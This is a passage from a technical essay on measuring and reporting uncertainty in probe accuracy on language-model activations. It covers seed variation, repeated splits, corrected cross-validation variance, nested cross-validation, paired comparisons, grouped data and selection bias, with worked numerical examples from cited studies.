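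The first run used seed 42 for the split and left the starting weights unseeded. Three further runs used seeds 43, 44 and 45, each of which set both the split and the starting weights. The spread across runs therefore combines variation from both sources. Reblitz-Richardson rightly argues that this total is what matters for checking whether a trend is repeatable. But it doesn't separate the variation that a better fitting procedure would remove from the variation that could only be reduced with more sentence pairs.

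The total was large enough to affect one of the paper's findings. Reblitz-Richardson recorded the training step at which accuracy, averaged over the layers, first reached 70%. For the moral pairs, this happened at step 4,000 with two of the seeds and at step 7,000 with the other two, and the average curve reached 70% at step 5,000. A probe for grammatical errors reached 70% at step 6,000, but it was run with only one seed, so nobody knows how far that result would move with others. The paper places the moral pairs before grammar, yet two of the four seeds give the opposite order. The paper's main argument doesn't depend on this ordering.

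A second finding shows the opposite problem, a result that is consistent across seeds but easy to misread. Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the test activations and recorded how much it took to push a probe's accuracy below 60%. Between steps 7,000 and 30,000, this amount fell from 4.65 to 2.46 on average. Under a rule fixed in advance, the fall counted as real if it was at least 1.0 and larger than the standard deviation across seeds at either end. That standard deviation was at most 0.84, so the fall of 2.19 met both conditions. But when Reblitz-Richardson repeated the analysis with each layer's activations rescaled to a common size, the decline disappeared. It had come largely from the scale of the activations, which does not change with the split or the starting weights.

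### The best of 100 seeds

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* provides the clearest evidence on starting weights. It trained every type of probe with 100 seeds to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Each update used the whole training set, so the order of the data had no effect. For each type, the paper selected the probe with the lowest validation loss and reported its loss on separate test data. The loss is a weighted error rate in which false alarms on ordinary requests count most. The table gives the test loss of the seed with the median validation loss, the selected seed, and the seed with the lowest test loss.

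| Probe | Median seed | Chosen seed | Best seed on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 6.4% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Linear, peak of a running average | 8.4% | 8.6% | 4.7% |
| Attention | 3.8% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| MultiMax (adds up the highest token scores) | 7.6% | 5.4% | 2.9% |

The averaging linear probe hardly changes with the seed, as expected from the argument about a single optimum, but the attention and MultiMax probes change a lot. The second row is more surprising, because this probe is trained in the same way as the averaging one and differs only in how it combines the token scores afterwards. Small differences in the weights probably cancel in an average but not in a maximum, especially since some test prompts are close to a million tokens long. A probe's sensitivity to its seed can therefore depend on how it is used as well as how it is trained.

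Across all types of probe, choosing the best seed on validation data lowered the test loss by a mean of 0.8 points and a median of 0.3. The gap between the best type of probe and the averaging linear probe, each at its median seed, was 3.9 points. The researchers conclude that choosing the architecture deserves more effort than choosing the seed.

Reporting the best of many seeds is legitimate if the researcher chooses the seed using only validation data. The score then measures a procedure that someone deploying a probe can also follow, such as training 100 probes and keeping the one that scores best on validation data. A fair comparison gives every method the same number of attempts. The score does not show how a typical probe performs, so a researcher who reports it should also report the median score across seeds.

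Choosing by test score, by contrast, would have cut the reported loss in the second row of the table from 8.6% to 4.7%. The bias is also large when the seed controls the split. Suppose that a probe always gets the same 510 of the 600 texts right, whichever texts it trains on, so that its accuracy is 85%. Its score on a random 120 of the 600 texts still has a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The highest of 20 such scores is on average 5.4 points above the mean, so a researcher who tried 20 splits and reported the best one would typically claim about 90%.

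Choosing a seed by its validation score can also miss the best one. In the second row, the chosen seed did slightly worse than the median seed. The test set had long prompts and the validation set had none, so the best seed on the validation set was not necessarily good on the test set. The researchers suggest that a better mix of validation data might bring the choice closer to the best seed.

The researchers' error bars for probes cover only a new draw of 100 seeds. They fitted a smooth distribution to the observed pairs of validation and test losses, drew new sets of seeds from it, and picked the best of each set by validation loss. The test prompts stay the same. When they report that their best probes beat older ones with statistical significance, they are therefore claiming that the ranking would hold for new seeds, and the claim does not cover new prompts. They justify keeping the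 prompts fixed by saying that seed selection caused more variation than the finite test set. That may well be true of the total loss, but some parts of the test set look small. The false-alarm rates on harmless multi-turn conversations about security are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests 61 conversations. The probe they selected for further experiments raised a false alarm on 11.5% of them, or 7, with a standard error of about 4 points. This category has a low weight in the total.

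### What can change with the seed fixed

Fixing every seed doesn't guarantee identical activations. Computers round after every addition, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of its terms. On a graphics processor, that order can depend on how many texts the model processes at once. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how this affects probes, using three language models, batches of 4, 8 and 16 texts, and three number formats that differ in how coarsely they round. Khatri trained 768 probes to recognise spam or the sentiment of film reviews, each under one configuration, and tested them under the others.

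For probes that read the last token of the prompt, the effect was negligible. Accuracy changed by at most 0.47 points in 1,392 comparisons, and 0.076% of verdicts changed. At that rate, about one in eleven test sets of 120 texts would contain a changed verdict. With 32-bit numbers, changing only the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

Probes that read text generated by the model were less stable. Khatri had the models always choose the most likely next token, so there was no sampling seed to vary. Even so, with bfloat16, a low-precision 16-bit format, changing the batch size led the model to a different token in 25% of cases by the twentieth generated token, because rounding had earlier changed which of several nearly tied tokens ranked first. Across all the changes of batch size and format, 2.8% of the probes' verdicts at the twentieth token changed. The share was 12.9% where the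 generated text had diverged and 0.15% where it had not.

Accuracy at the twentieth token moved by only 0.31 points on average, about a ninth of the share of verdicts that changed, because most of the changes cancelled out. Likewise, two probes trained with different seeds may have equal accuracy but flag different texts, so a researcher checking whether a probe is repeatable should count the texts on which the two runs disagree as well as comparing their scores.

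Khatri trained each probe with only one seed. A second run with the same seed and stored activations reproduced every score exactly, which confirms that the software is repeatable but does not measure how much the scores would change with a new training seed. Khatri acknowledges that without that measurement one can't judge whether 0.47 points is large or small for a probe. At 85% accuracy, the larger test set of 1,066 texts gives a standard error of about 1.1 points, so 0.47 points is at least small compared with the sampling error.

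### A new network

The seeds discussed so far affect only the probe or the use of a finished model. The network's own weights also depend on a seed, but probe studies rarely change it because retraining a language model is expensive. An older study of a small network shows when this matters. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, then trained two-layer probes to read from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white. At the best layer, the probes misclassified 1.7% of squares in a network trained on 20 million synthetic games and 9.4% in one trained on championship games. The error was never below 25% in a network with random weights.

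Retraining the probe with new seeds would show whether the 1.7% is repeatable for that network, but not whether a second network, trained on the same games from different starting weights, would also give 1.7%. This doesn't matter for a claim about one released model, since everyone uses the same weights. But a claim about what a certain kind of training produces rests on a single network, however many probes a researcher trains on it.

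### Separating the sources

To find out how much each source contributes, a researcher can change one while holding the others fixed. This requires a separate seed for each. In the running example one could draw 10 splits and train 5 probes on each, all with different starting weights. The score of probe j on split i is then

scoreᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + eᵢⱼ

where μ is the overall mean, aᵢ is the effect of the split and eᵢⱼ is the effect of the starting weights. The variance among the five scores of one split, averaged over the ten splits, estimates Var(e). The variance among the ten split means estimates Var(a) + Var(e)/5, because each mean still contains a fifth of the variance from the starting weights. Subtracting gives Var(a).

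Suppose that the standard deviation is 1 point for scores on the same split and 3.5 points for the split means. Then Var(a) is 3.5² − 1²/5 = 12.05, so the split contributes a standard deviation of about 3.5 points and the starting weights contribute 1 point. A single run on a single split would have a total standard deviation of √(12.05 + 1), or 3.6 points. Training 100 probes on one split and averaging their scores would reduce the contribution of the starting weights to 0.1 points, but the total would only fall to 3.5. Training one probe on each of 100 splits would use the same compute and give far more information. For a penalised logistic regression that has converged, Var(e) is practically zero, so there is no reason to retrain with different starting weights.

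A new split changes both the training texts and the test texts, so the split effect combines two sources of variation. To separate them, one can fix a test set and draw several training sets from the remaining texts. If 120 texts stay in the test set and each probe trains on a random 240 of the other 480, the scores vary only because of the training texts and the starting weights. This spread applies to probes trained on 240 texts, whose scores usually vary more than those of probes trained on 480.

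## How should variation across splits be measured and reported?

A researcher with 600 labelled texts usually can't collect another 600 to see how much a probe's score would change. The usual substitute is to split the same texts in many ways, train a new probe each time, and measure how much the scores vary.

### Random splits, folds and the bootstrap

The simplest method is to repeat the random 80/20 split J times and report the mean of the J scores. Researchers usually stratify the splits, keeping the proportion of positives the same in both parts. Because the test texts are chosen at random, about 64 of the 600 texts will not have appeared in any test set after 10 splits.

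In k-fold cross-validation, every text is in the test set exactly once. Repeated k-fold cross-validation shuffles the texts into new folds and starts again.

The bootstrap draws examples at random with replacement, and researchers use it in two ways. The first is to resample only the test set. They draw 120 texts with replacement from the 120 test texts, recompute the accuracy of the same probe, and repeat this a few thousand times. The standard deviation of the results estimates the test-set standard error. For accuracy, this is close to the binomial 3.3 points, so the method is more useful for scores such as AUROC that have no equally simple formula. The second is to resample the training data by drawing 600 texts with replacement from all 600. Each sample contains about 379 different texts, and the other 221 or so serve as the test set.

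Any step that uses the labels, including choosing the penalty, has to run again within the training part of each split. Choosing the penalty often requires an inner cross-validation on the training texts, which multiplies the number of fits. Varoquaux and colleagues found that sensible default settings can work better than tuned ones in brain decoders, particularly those that are not sparse. Fixing λ in advance is therefore reasonable for a probe with an L2 penalty.

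### What each procedure estimates

The procedures differ in whether they estimate the accuracy of one fitted probe or the average accuracy of probes trained in the same way. They also differ in the training set size to which the estimate applies.

| Procedure | Different training texts per probe | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| One 80/20 split | 480 | This probe's accuracy, or less precisely the average accuracy |
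| Bootstrap of the test texts | 480 | The error in the score above, as an estimate of this probe's accuracy |
| Repeated 80/20 splits | 480 | Average accuracy with 480 training texts |
| Five-fold, once or repeated | 480 | Average accuracy with 480 training texts |
| Ten-fold, once or repeated | 540 | Average accuracy with 540 training texts |
| Bootstrap of the training texts | About 379 | Average accuracy with a smaller training set |

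Cross-validation on 600 texts doesn't measure the accuracy of the probe that the researcher finally fits on those texts. Bates and colleagues prove this for ordinary least-squares regression with normally distributed noise. Given the inputs, the fitted coefficients are statistically independent of the residuals (the differences between the observed and fitted values). The model's true error depends only on the coefficients, and the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, so an unusually good estimate is no evidence that the fitted model is unusually good. Cross-validating on another dataset with the same inputs and freshly drawn labels would estimate that model's error just as well.

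The proof doesn't cover penalised logistic regression with more dimensions than examples. But the experiment on breast cancer patients described earlier also found a weak relation between estimated and true error, and Bates and colleagues cite other work that observed it. Researchers should therefore treat cross-validated accuracy as an estimate of the training procedure's average accuracy, rather than the accuracy of one particular trained probe.

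Bates and colleagues also warn that training on 480 texts instead of all 600 may noticeably bias the accuracy estimate for sparse methods, which can behave very differently on the smaller sample.

### Why the folds can't show their own error

If five-fold cross-validation gives 85% accuracy, the binomial standard error of 1.5 points is usually too small, because each text also helps train the probes that classify texts in the other folds.

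Let eᵢ be 1 if the prediction for text i is wrong and 0 if it is right. Write a₁ for the variance of eᵢ, a₂ for the covariance between two texts in the same fold, and a₃ for the covariance between two texts in different folds. With n texts and K folds, the variance of the mean error is

[a₁ + (n/K − 1)a₂ + (n − n/K)a₃]/n

For five folds of 120, the variance is (a₁ + 119a₂ + 480a₃)/600. The usual formula keeps a₁ but omits the covariances, a₂ and a₃. These may be tiny, but they add up because each prediction can be correlated with 599 others. If every correlation were 0.003, the true variance would be 2.8 times what the usual formula gives.

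Bates and colleagues show the effect in a simulation that resembles a small probing study. They generated 90 examples with 1,000 dimensions, only four of which affected the label, and fitted an L1-penalized logistic regression. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The estimated variance was too small by a factor of about 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

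One might hope to estimate the covariances from the same run and add them back. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, prove that no estimator of this variance is unbiased for all distributions. For estimators built from squares and products of the errors, the reason takes only a few lines. Let μ be the expected error rate. One run provides three relevant averages, with these expected values:

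- the squares eᵢ²: a₁ + μ²
- the products eᵢeⱼ within a fold: a₂ + μ²
- the products eᵢeⱼ between folds: a₃ + μ²

The estimator must weight these averages by 1/n, (n/K − 1)/n and (n − n/K)/n to get the right amounts of a₁, a₂ and a₃. The weights add up to 1, so the result also contains μ². But μ is unknown, and the obvious estimate of μ², the square of the observed mean error, has an expected value of μ² plus the variance being estimated.

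If the 600 texts happen to be easier than usual, the score is too high in every fold. The folds may still agree closely, so comparing them does not reveal the problem. The theorem does not rule out estimators that are slightly biased, rely on an assumption, or use more than one run of cross-validation.

### A correction for repeated splits

Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a correction that relies on an assumption. Suppose each of J scores has variance σ², and any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their mean is

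σ²[1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

As J grows, this approaches ρσ² instead of zero. The sample variance S² of the J scores doesn't estimate σ² either. Whatever the scores have in common moves them all together and adds nothing to their spread, so the expected value of S² is σ²(1 − ρ). Dividing the variance of the mean by this expected value gives

variance of the mean = [1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)] × S²

The correlation is still unknown. Nadeau and Bengio assume that it equals the share of the data used for testing, n_test/(n_test + n_train), or 0.2 for an 80/20 split. Then ρ/(1 − ρ) is n_test/n_train, and

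variance of the mean = (1/J + n_test/n_train) × S²

With an 80/20 split, n_test/n_train is 0.25. If the scores have a standard deviation S of 4 points, the standard errors of their mean are:

| Number of splits | S divided by √J | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 points | 2.4 points |
| 100 | 0.4 points | 2.0 points |
| 1,000 | 0.1 points | 2.0 points |

The correction keeps the error from falling below 2 points, however many splits are run, because every split divides the same 600 texts. Only more texts can lower that limit. Without the correction, a researcher could make the error as small as desired by running more splits. Running 100 splits instead of 10 is still worthwhile for a probe that trains quickly, partly because it gives a better estimate of S. It also narrows the 95% interval, which uses Student's t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom, from ±5.4 points to ±4.0.

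The correlation is assumed to be 0.2 because two random test sets of 120 texts share 24 on average, or 20% of each. If the probe classified each text the same way whichever 480 texts it trained on, these shared texts would be the only link between two scores, and the correlation would be exactly 0.2. This is true of the earlier example, in which the probe always gets the same 510 texts right. Its scores have a standard deviation of 2.9 points across splits. Half of that is about 1.5 points, which matches the binomial formula for 600 independent texts.

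Real probes depend on their training texts. Two random training sets of 480 share 384 texts on average, which may make the scores more alike than the assumption allows. The corrected error would then be too small. Bates and colleagues object that this kind of estimate uses only the sample size and the variation of the errors, so it doesn't measure the covariance that causes the problem.

Varoquaux's simulations, in which intervals computed from 50 splits were far too narrow, allow a rough check of the correction. For 50 splits with a fifth of the data held out, the correction makes an interval 3.7 times as wide. The corrected 90% range is ±12.5 points for 30 samples (the actual range was ±15.3), ±7.3 for 100 (actual ±8.1), ±4.0 for 300 (actual ±4.1) and ±2.2 for 1,000 (actual ±2.1). In these simulations, the correction works well from a few hundred samples upwards, but with fewer samples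 the corrected intervals are still somewhat too narrow.

The formula can overstate the uncertainty in k-fold cross-validation. The test sets in a single five-fold run don't overlap, so for a probe that hardly depends on its training texts, the corrected standard error would be 1.5 times as large as it should be. With many repeats of five-fold cross-validation, it is about right. Some papers report the variation between repeats as the uncertainty, but this is much too small. For example, a probe that always gets the same 510 texts right scores exactly 85% in every repeat, so its standard deviation across repeats is zero.

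### Estimating the error by nested cross-validation

Comparing estimates that share no data also avoids the problem. One older proposal does this by splitting the dataset into halves and running cross-validation in each. In the example, however, each probe would train on only 240 texts, and Bates and colleagues note that the resulting standard error is typically much too large.

Their own method is nested cross-validation. (The same name often refers to choosing a probe's settings in an inner loop, which is a different use of a similar design.) It checks how well cross-validation predicts the score on texts that it has not used. With five folds and 600 texts, one round goes as follows:

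1. Hold out one fold of 120 texts.
2. Run four-fold cross-validation on the other 480, training each probe on 360. Call the resulting accuracy C.
3. Train a probe on all 480 and measure its accuracy H on the 120 held-out texts.
4. Record the squared difference (C − H)².

The program repeats this with each fold held out, then with many new partitions, and averages the results.

The squared difference is too large as a measure of the error in C, because H is itself an estimate from 120 texts. Let A be the true accuracy of the probe trained on the 480. The held-out texts had no influence on C or A, so the error in H is unrelated to the error in C, and the expected squares simply add:

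E(C − H)² = E(C − A)² + E(H − A)²

The last term is the ordinary test-set variance. Subtracting an estimate of it from the average of (C − H)² leaves the mean squared error of cross-validation. Suppose that average is 16, with C and H in percentage points. At 85% accuracy, the test-set variance for 120 texts is 10.6. This leaves 5.4, or a typical error of 2.3 points for cross-validation on 480 texts. If the squared error is inversely proportional to the number of texts, the typical error for 600 texts is about 2.1 points.

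*Confidence intervals for the Cox model test error from cross-validation* (2022) applies the method to models of survival time and also describes a correction for bias, which arises because the inner probes train on only three fifths of the data. Bates and colleagues obtained intervals with approximately the right coverage in many experiments where ordinary cross-validation intervals missed the true error two to three times as often as they should. The method corrects the width of the interval but doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having little data.

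The interval is for the accuracy of the fitted probe, even though cross-validation estimates the average accuracy more precisely. Bates and colleagues say they made this choice because they knew how to estimate the error for the fitted model but, at the time of writing, did not know how to do so for the average.

Each partition in the example requires 25 fits, so 100 partitions require 2,500. That is manageable for a logistic regression on stored activations, and *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) aims to reduce the computation for models of this type. That many fits would be impractical for a fine-tuned language model. For a routine probe result, the corrected standard error from 100 splits is a reasonable substitute.

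### Comparing two probes on the same texts

Many papers compare probes, for example at two layers of a network. If each probe has its own test set, differences between the test sets can hide a real difference between the probes or create a false one. Varoquaux examined a public competition to predict schizophrenia from brain scans, in which every method was scored once on 30 people and again on 28 different people. The two scores for the same method could differ by around 15 points.

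When both probes classify the same texts, a text that is easy for both raises both scores and has no effect on the difference. Bates and colleagues cite work showing that comparing two models is, in some sense, statistically easier than estimating the error of either. Suppose that a probe on layer 20 gets 102 of the 120 test texts right, and a probe on layer 12 gets 96:

| | Layer 12 right | Layer 12 wrong |
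|---|---|---|
| Layer 20 right | 91 | 11 |
| Layer 20 wrong | 5 | 13 |

The difference is 5 points. If the two scores came from separate test sets, its standard error would be 4.9 points. Because both probes were scored on the same texts and agree on 104 of them, it is 3.3 points. The other 16 texts split 11 to 5, so McNemar's test gives (11 − 5)²/16 = 2.25, below the 3.84 required for significance at the 5% level. An exact calculation is safer with so few disagreements. If each disagreement were equally likely to favor either probe, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 5 would occur about 21% of the time.

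McNemar's test treats both probes as fixed, so a significant result would show only that these two probes differ in accuracy on new texts from the same source. Another training set might reverse the order, so the result would not show that layer 20 usually does better than layer 12.

The corrected resampled t-test accounts for the training set. In each split, the researcher trains both probes on the same 480 texts, tests them on the same 120, and applies Nadeau and Bengio's correction to the differences. The next table continues the example with ten splits and gives the number of correct answers out of 120.

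| Split | Layer 20 | Layer 12 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 96 | 6 |
| 2 | 94 | 94 | 0 |
| 3 | 107 | 103 | 4 |
| 4 | 99 | 100 | −1 |
| 5 | 109 | 102 | 7 |
| 6 | 96 | 95 | 1 |
| 7 | 104 | 99 | 5 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 9 | 106 | 103 | 3 |
| 10 | 103 | 98 | 5 |
| Mean | 102.0 | 99.0 | 3.0 |
| Standard deviation | 4.8 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

An ordinary paired t-test divides the mean difference by 2.83/√10, which gives t = 3.35, significant at the 1% level. But the ten splits reuse the same 600 texts, so they are not independent experiments. The corrected test accounts for this by dividing the mean difference by 2.83 × √(1/10 + 1/4), which gives t = 1.79, below the 2.26 required for significance at the 5% level with nine degrees of freedom. Although layer 20 did better in seven of the ten splits and worse in only one, the corrected 95% interval for its advantage runs from −0.7 to 5.7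 points.

### Examples that come in groups

Texts that share a topic or a template, like paraphrases of one sentence, are not independent, because a probe that misreads a topic may get most of its texts wrong together. With m texts per topic and a correlation r between the outcomes of two texts on the same topic, the variance of the accuracy is larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)r

If the 600 texts covered 25 topics with 24 texts each, and r were 0.1, this factor would be 3.3. The 120 test texts would come from five topics, and the standard error would rise from 3.3 to 5.9 points.

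The remedy is to treat the topic as the unit in every procedure. Random splits and folds assign whole topics to either the training or the test set, which also prevents leakage between related texts. The bootstrap draws topics with replacement, taking all of a topic's texts each time.

Said, Oguntade and colleagues do this throughout *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (September 2026), which examines how four language models represent sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba. For each language they had 100 pairs of messages, four on each of 25 topics, with one pleased and one annoyed message in each pair. They used ten topics to choose a layer and train a logistic regression probe, and evaluated it on the other 15. The test set therefore had 120 messages, as in the running example, but only 15 topics.

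To get an interval for the probe's accuracy, they drew 15 topics with replacement 1,000 times and kept the probe fixed. In most of the results for the layers they selected, this topic interval is between 0.7 and 1.05 times as wide as a binomial interval for 120 messages. This is probably because each pair contains one message of each class, so a probe that leans towards "pleased" tends to get one message right and the other wrong, and the two effects partly cancel. But for one model's English result, the accuracy was 75.0% with an interval from 63.3% to 85.0%, which is 1.4 times the binomial width. A researcher can't know in advance whether the topic interval will be wider than the binomial one.

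One probe got all 120 English messages right, and its bootstrap interval ran from 100% to 100%, because every resample of a perfect result is also perfect. Said and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the probe is always accurate. Even if one topic in five caused errors, a random set of 15 topics would include no such topic about 3.5% of the time.

Said and colleagues were mainly interested in how closely directions computed from different topics agree. They computed each direction in activation space by subtracting the mean activation of the annoyed messages from that of the pleased ones. Researchers often use such a direction to represent a concept. Said and colleagues divided the evaluation topics into two halves, computed a direction from each, and measured the agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They averaged this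 similarity over 100 divisions.

To estimate the uncertainty of the agreement, they deleted one of the 15 topics at a time and recomputed it. This procedure is called the jackknife. If T₍₋ⱼ₎ is the result without topic j, T̄ is the mean of the 15 results and m = 15, the standard error is

√[((m − 1)/m) Σⱼ (T₍₋ⱼ₎ − T̄)²]

The factor in front is large because deleting one topic changes the result only slightly. For a simple mean, each deletion moves the result by 1/(m − 1) of that topic's distance from the mean, and the formula gives exactly the usual standard error. The jackknife suits this quantity better than the bootstrap because a bootstrap sample contains some topics twice, and copies that fell into different halves would make the directions look more alike than they are.

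A probe's accuracy can be stable without its weights being stable, so it matters which quantity a researcher resamples. For the smallest model in Yoruba, a probe on the last token reached 62.5% accuracy (interval 54.2% to 71.7%), which is better than chance, but the agreement between directions was only 0.10 (interval −0.10 to 0.30). The same model's agreement in English was 0.85. In all 23 comparisons, the weights of logistic regression probes agreed less than the simple directions did.

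The intervals hold the selected layer fixed. Said and colleagues also repeated the whole analysis, including the choice of layer, with 20 different assignments of topics to the selection and evaluation sets. For one model's English result, averaged over tokens, the original assignment gave an agreement of 0.47, the lowest of the 20, and the median was 0.72. They rightly describe such ranges as observed variation, not confidence limits, because the 20 assignments reuse the same texts. The intervals also don't cover new authors. Three people wrote the messages in each language, each on a separate block of topics, so the effects of author and topic can't be separated.

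### What to report

Readers need enough detail to tell which sources of variation the error bars include. For the running example, the report below uses the ten scores from layer 20 in the comparison above. From the mean alone, readers could not reconstruct the interval or see that a single split could have produced a score anywhere from 78% to 91%.

The baseline should go through the same procedure as the real probe. A permutation test does this by shuffling the labels, running all ten splits and recording the mean score, then repeating with new shuffles. Because the shuffled runs reuse texts in the same way as the real one, the test accounts for the overlap between splits. Varoquaux writes that permutation tests give good statistical control, but his literature search suggested that only about 15% of brain-decoding studies used them. These tests assess only whether a probe beats chance,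 so the report should also include the interval.

| Item | Report for the running example (illustrative figures) |
|---|---|
| Data | 600 texts, each on a different topic; 300 positive and 300 negative |
| Inputs | 4,096 residual dimensions, layer 20, last token; layer fixed in advance |
| Probe | Logistic regression with an L2 penalty; λ fixed in advance |
| Split | 480 for training and 120 for testing, with 60 of each class in the test set |
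| What the seed changes | The split only; the solver starts from zero and runs to convergence |
| Number of splits | 10 |
| Mean accuracy | 85.0% |
| Standard deviation and range across splits | 4.0 points; 78.3% to 90.8% |
| Corrected standard error | 2.4 points |
| Corrected 95% interval for average accuracy with 480 training texts | 79.6% to 90.4% |
| Baseline: always the same answer | 50.0% |
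| Baseline: 200 label shuffles, ten splits each | Mean 50.1%, highest 56.3% |

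## Which errors remain however many splits are run?

The corrected interval for the running example, 79.6% to 90.4%, allows for the fact that other texts would have given another score. It doesn't allow for bias, the amount by which a procedure is too high or too low on average. The expected squared error of an estimate is

bias² + variance

Running more splits lowers the variance, down to a limit set by the 600 texts, but does not reduce the bias. If a procedure overstates accuracy by 5 points on average, the mean of 1,000 splits will also be about 5 points too high, however closely the scores agree.

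### The best of 32 layers

Researchers often train a probe on every layer and report the best score. Suppose a model has 32 layers, every layer's probe has a true accuracy of 80%, and the probes' errors are independent. Each score on 120 test texts has a standard error of 3.65 points. The largest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer would appear to reach 87.6%, 7.6 points too high.

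Real layers don't have independent errors. All the probes classify the same 120 texts, and each layer only adds to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers have similar activations and their probes tend to fail on the same texts. An unusually easy test set raises every score without favouring any layer. If the scores of any two layers have correlation ρ, only the part of the variance that they don't share can decide the winner, and the bias shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ):

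| Correlation between layers | Average overstatement of the best layer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.6 points |
| 0.5 | 5.3 points |
| 0.8 | 3.4 points |
| 0.9 | 2.4 points |

Averaging each layer's accuracy over many splits reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. With 600 texts, each layer's accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points however many times each text is tested, so the best of 32 independent layers would still look 3.4 points too good.

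Choosing the layer on validation data removes this bias, just as choosing a seed that way does. With the 384/96/120 division, the chosen layer's score on the 96 validation texts is too high, by about 8.5 points if the layers are independent, but its score on the 120 test texts is not inflated by the choice.

Nested cross-validation (here, choosing settings in an inner loop) does the same without permanently setting aside 96 texts. For each outer fold, the researcher compares the 32 layers by cross-validation within the 480 training texts, refits the probe on the best layer, and scores it on the 120 held-out texts. With four inner folds, this takes 645 fits. Different outer folds may choose different layers, so the result estimates the accuracy of the procedure "try 32 layers and keep the best", not the accuracy of a probe on layer 20.

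Nested cross-validation has to include the choices that most affect the score. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 11 language models to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They projected the activations onto a few directions that vary strongly with the label, and used nested cross-validation to check whether choosing the number of directions had inflated their results. Nested and ordinary cross-validation differed by 0.005 in AUROC for one model and −0.026 for another. But the ordinary cross-validation always used eight directions, so it didn't include the choice they were checking. The nested search also left out the choice of layer, which they made using the average score on the same held-out folds that supplied the reported results. In one model, changing the layer moved AUROC from 0.52 to 0.92, while changing the number of directions from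 one to five moved it only from 0.86 to 0.92. The inflation is probably below 0.03, which is small compared with scores of 0.80 to 0.97, because each dataset had at least 640 examples. It could be much larger with 120 test texts.

### Fitting and scoring on the same prompts

A more severe bias arises when a researcher has no separate test data. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) used 16 pairs of prompts to check whether a model's safety training was intact. Each pair had a harmful prompt and a harmless one, such as how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse. Messenger subtracted the mean activation of the harmless prompts from that of the harmful ones to get a direction, projected all the prompts' activations onto it, and divided the distance between the two class means by the pooled standard deviation.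 Messenger then chose the layer where this separation was largest, using the same 16 pairs to compute the direction, choose the layer and calculate the score.

The separation for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was 8.37. When Messenger resampled the 16 pairs 1,000 times, the 95% bootstrap interval ran from 3.64 to 7.95, entirely below the reported value. He attributes this to choosing a direction that suits those particular pairs.

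A short calculation shows how strong such an effect can be. Suppose that the activations are pure noise with variance s² in each of D independent directions. Each class mean then has variance s²/16 in every direction, and the squared distance between the two means is on average 2Ds²/16. Along the line that joins them, individual prompts have a standard deviation of about s. The separation is therefore about

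√(2D/16)

For D = 100 this is 3.5, which happens to be Messenger's threshold for intact safety training. On new prompts, the same direction would give an average separation of zero.

Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so the effective D can be far below 100. Messenger's two base models, which have had no safety training, had separations of only 0.48 and 0.69, so noise can't have contributed more than that to either. Both values also lie below their own intervals, which start at 0.52 and 0.76. An upward bias can't explain that, so Messenger's account of the 8.37 is at best incomplete.

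Bootstrapping doesn't correct the bias, because every resample scores the direction on prompts that helped determine it. Messenger recommends reporting the lower end of the interval, which is more cautious than reporting 8.37 but isn't a measurement on new prompts. Leave-one-out cross-validation would provide one by scoring each of the 16 pairs with a direction and layer chosen from the other 15.

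### Scores below chance

Bias can also lower a score. In the LessWrong post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) argued that a linear probe can read the XOR of many pairs of features from a language model. The XOR of two features is true when exactly one of them is true. As a control, he shuffled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B and retrained the probes, and some scored below 50%.

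A reader asked how a probe could score below 50%, since a probe with nothing to learn should end up always giving the more common answer, which is right at least half the time. Marks replied that his data consisted of 1,500 statements about cities and 1,500 negated statements, and that he had trained on 80% of each set and tested on the remaining 20%. He concluded that the training and test data, though drawn from the same source, were not independent.

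Suppose that in the running example exactly 300 of the 600 texts are positive and the split ignores the labels. If the training part has more positives than negatives, the test part must have more negatives than positives. A probe that learns only to predict the more common training label will therefore do worse than chance, with an average accuracy of 46.7%. Averaging over 1,000 splits would estimate that figure more precisely but would not move it closer to 50%.

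Stratifying the split preserves the overall balance of true and false statements but not the balance within each topic. Suppose a dataset has ten statements about India, five true and five false, and the training set contains all five true statements and three of the false ones. The two left for testing are both false. A probe that has learned to call statements about India true gets both wrong.

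Negations make this worse because a statement and its negation share nearly all their words but have opposite labels. When statements and their negations are split separately, about 80% of the test statements have their negation in the training set. A probe that gave each of those statements the label of its negation, and guessed on the rest, would score 10%.

Marks built a new dataset of 10,000 inputs from randomly generated text, to check that scores far below 50% don't appear with more data. The random texts also had no negated partners, so this changed two things at once. A commenter on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* proposed drawing perhaps 500 training and 100 test statements from each full dataset, both with replacement. This removes the forced imbalance, but about 28% of the test statements would also be in the training set, which would make the score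 too high.

### Keeping related texts together

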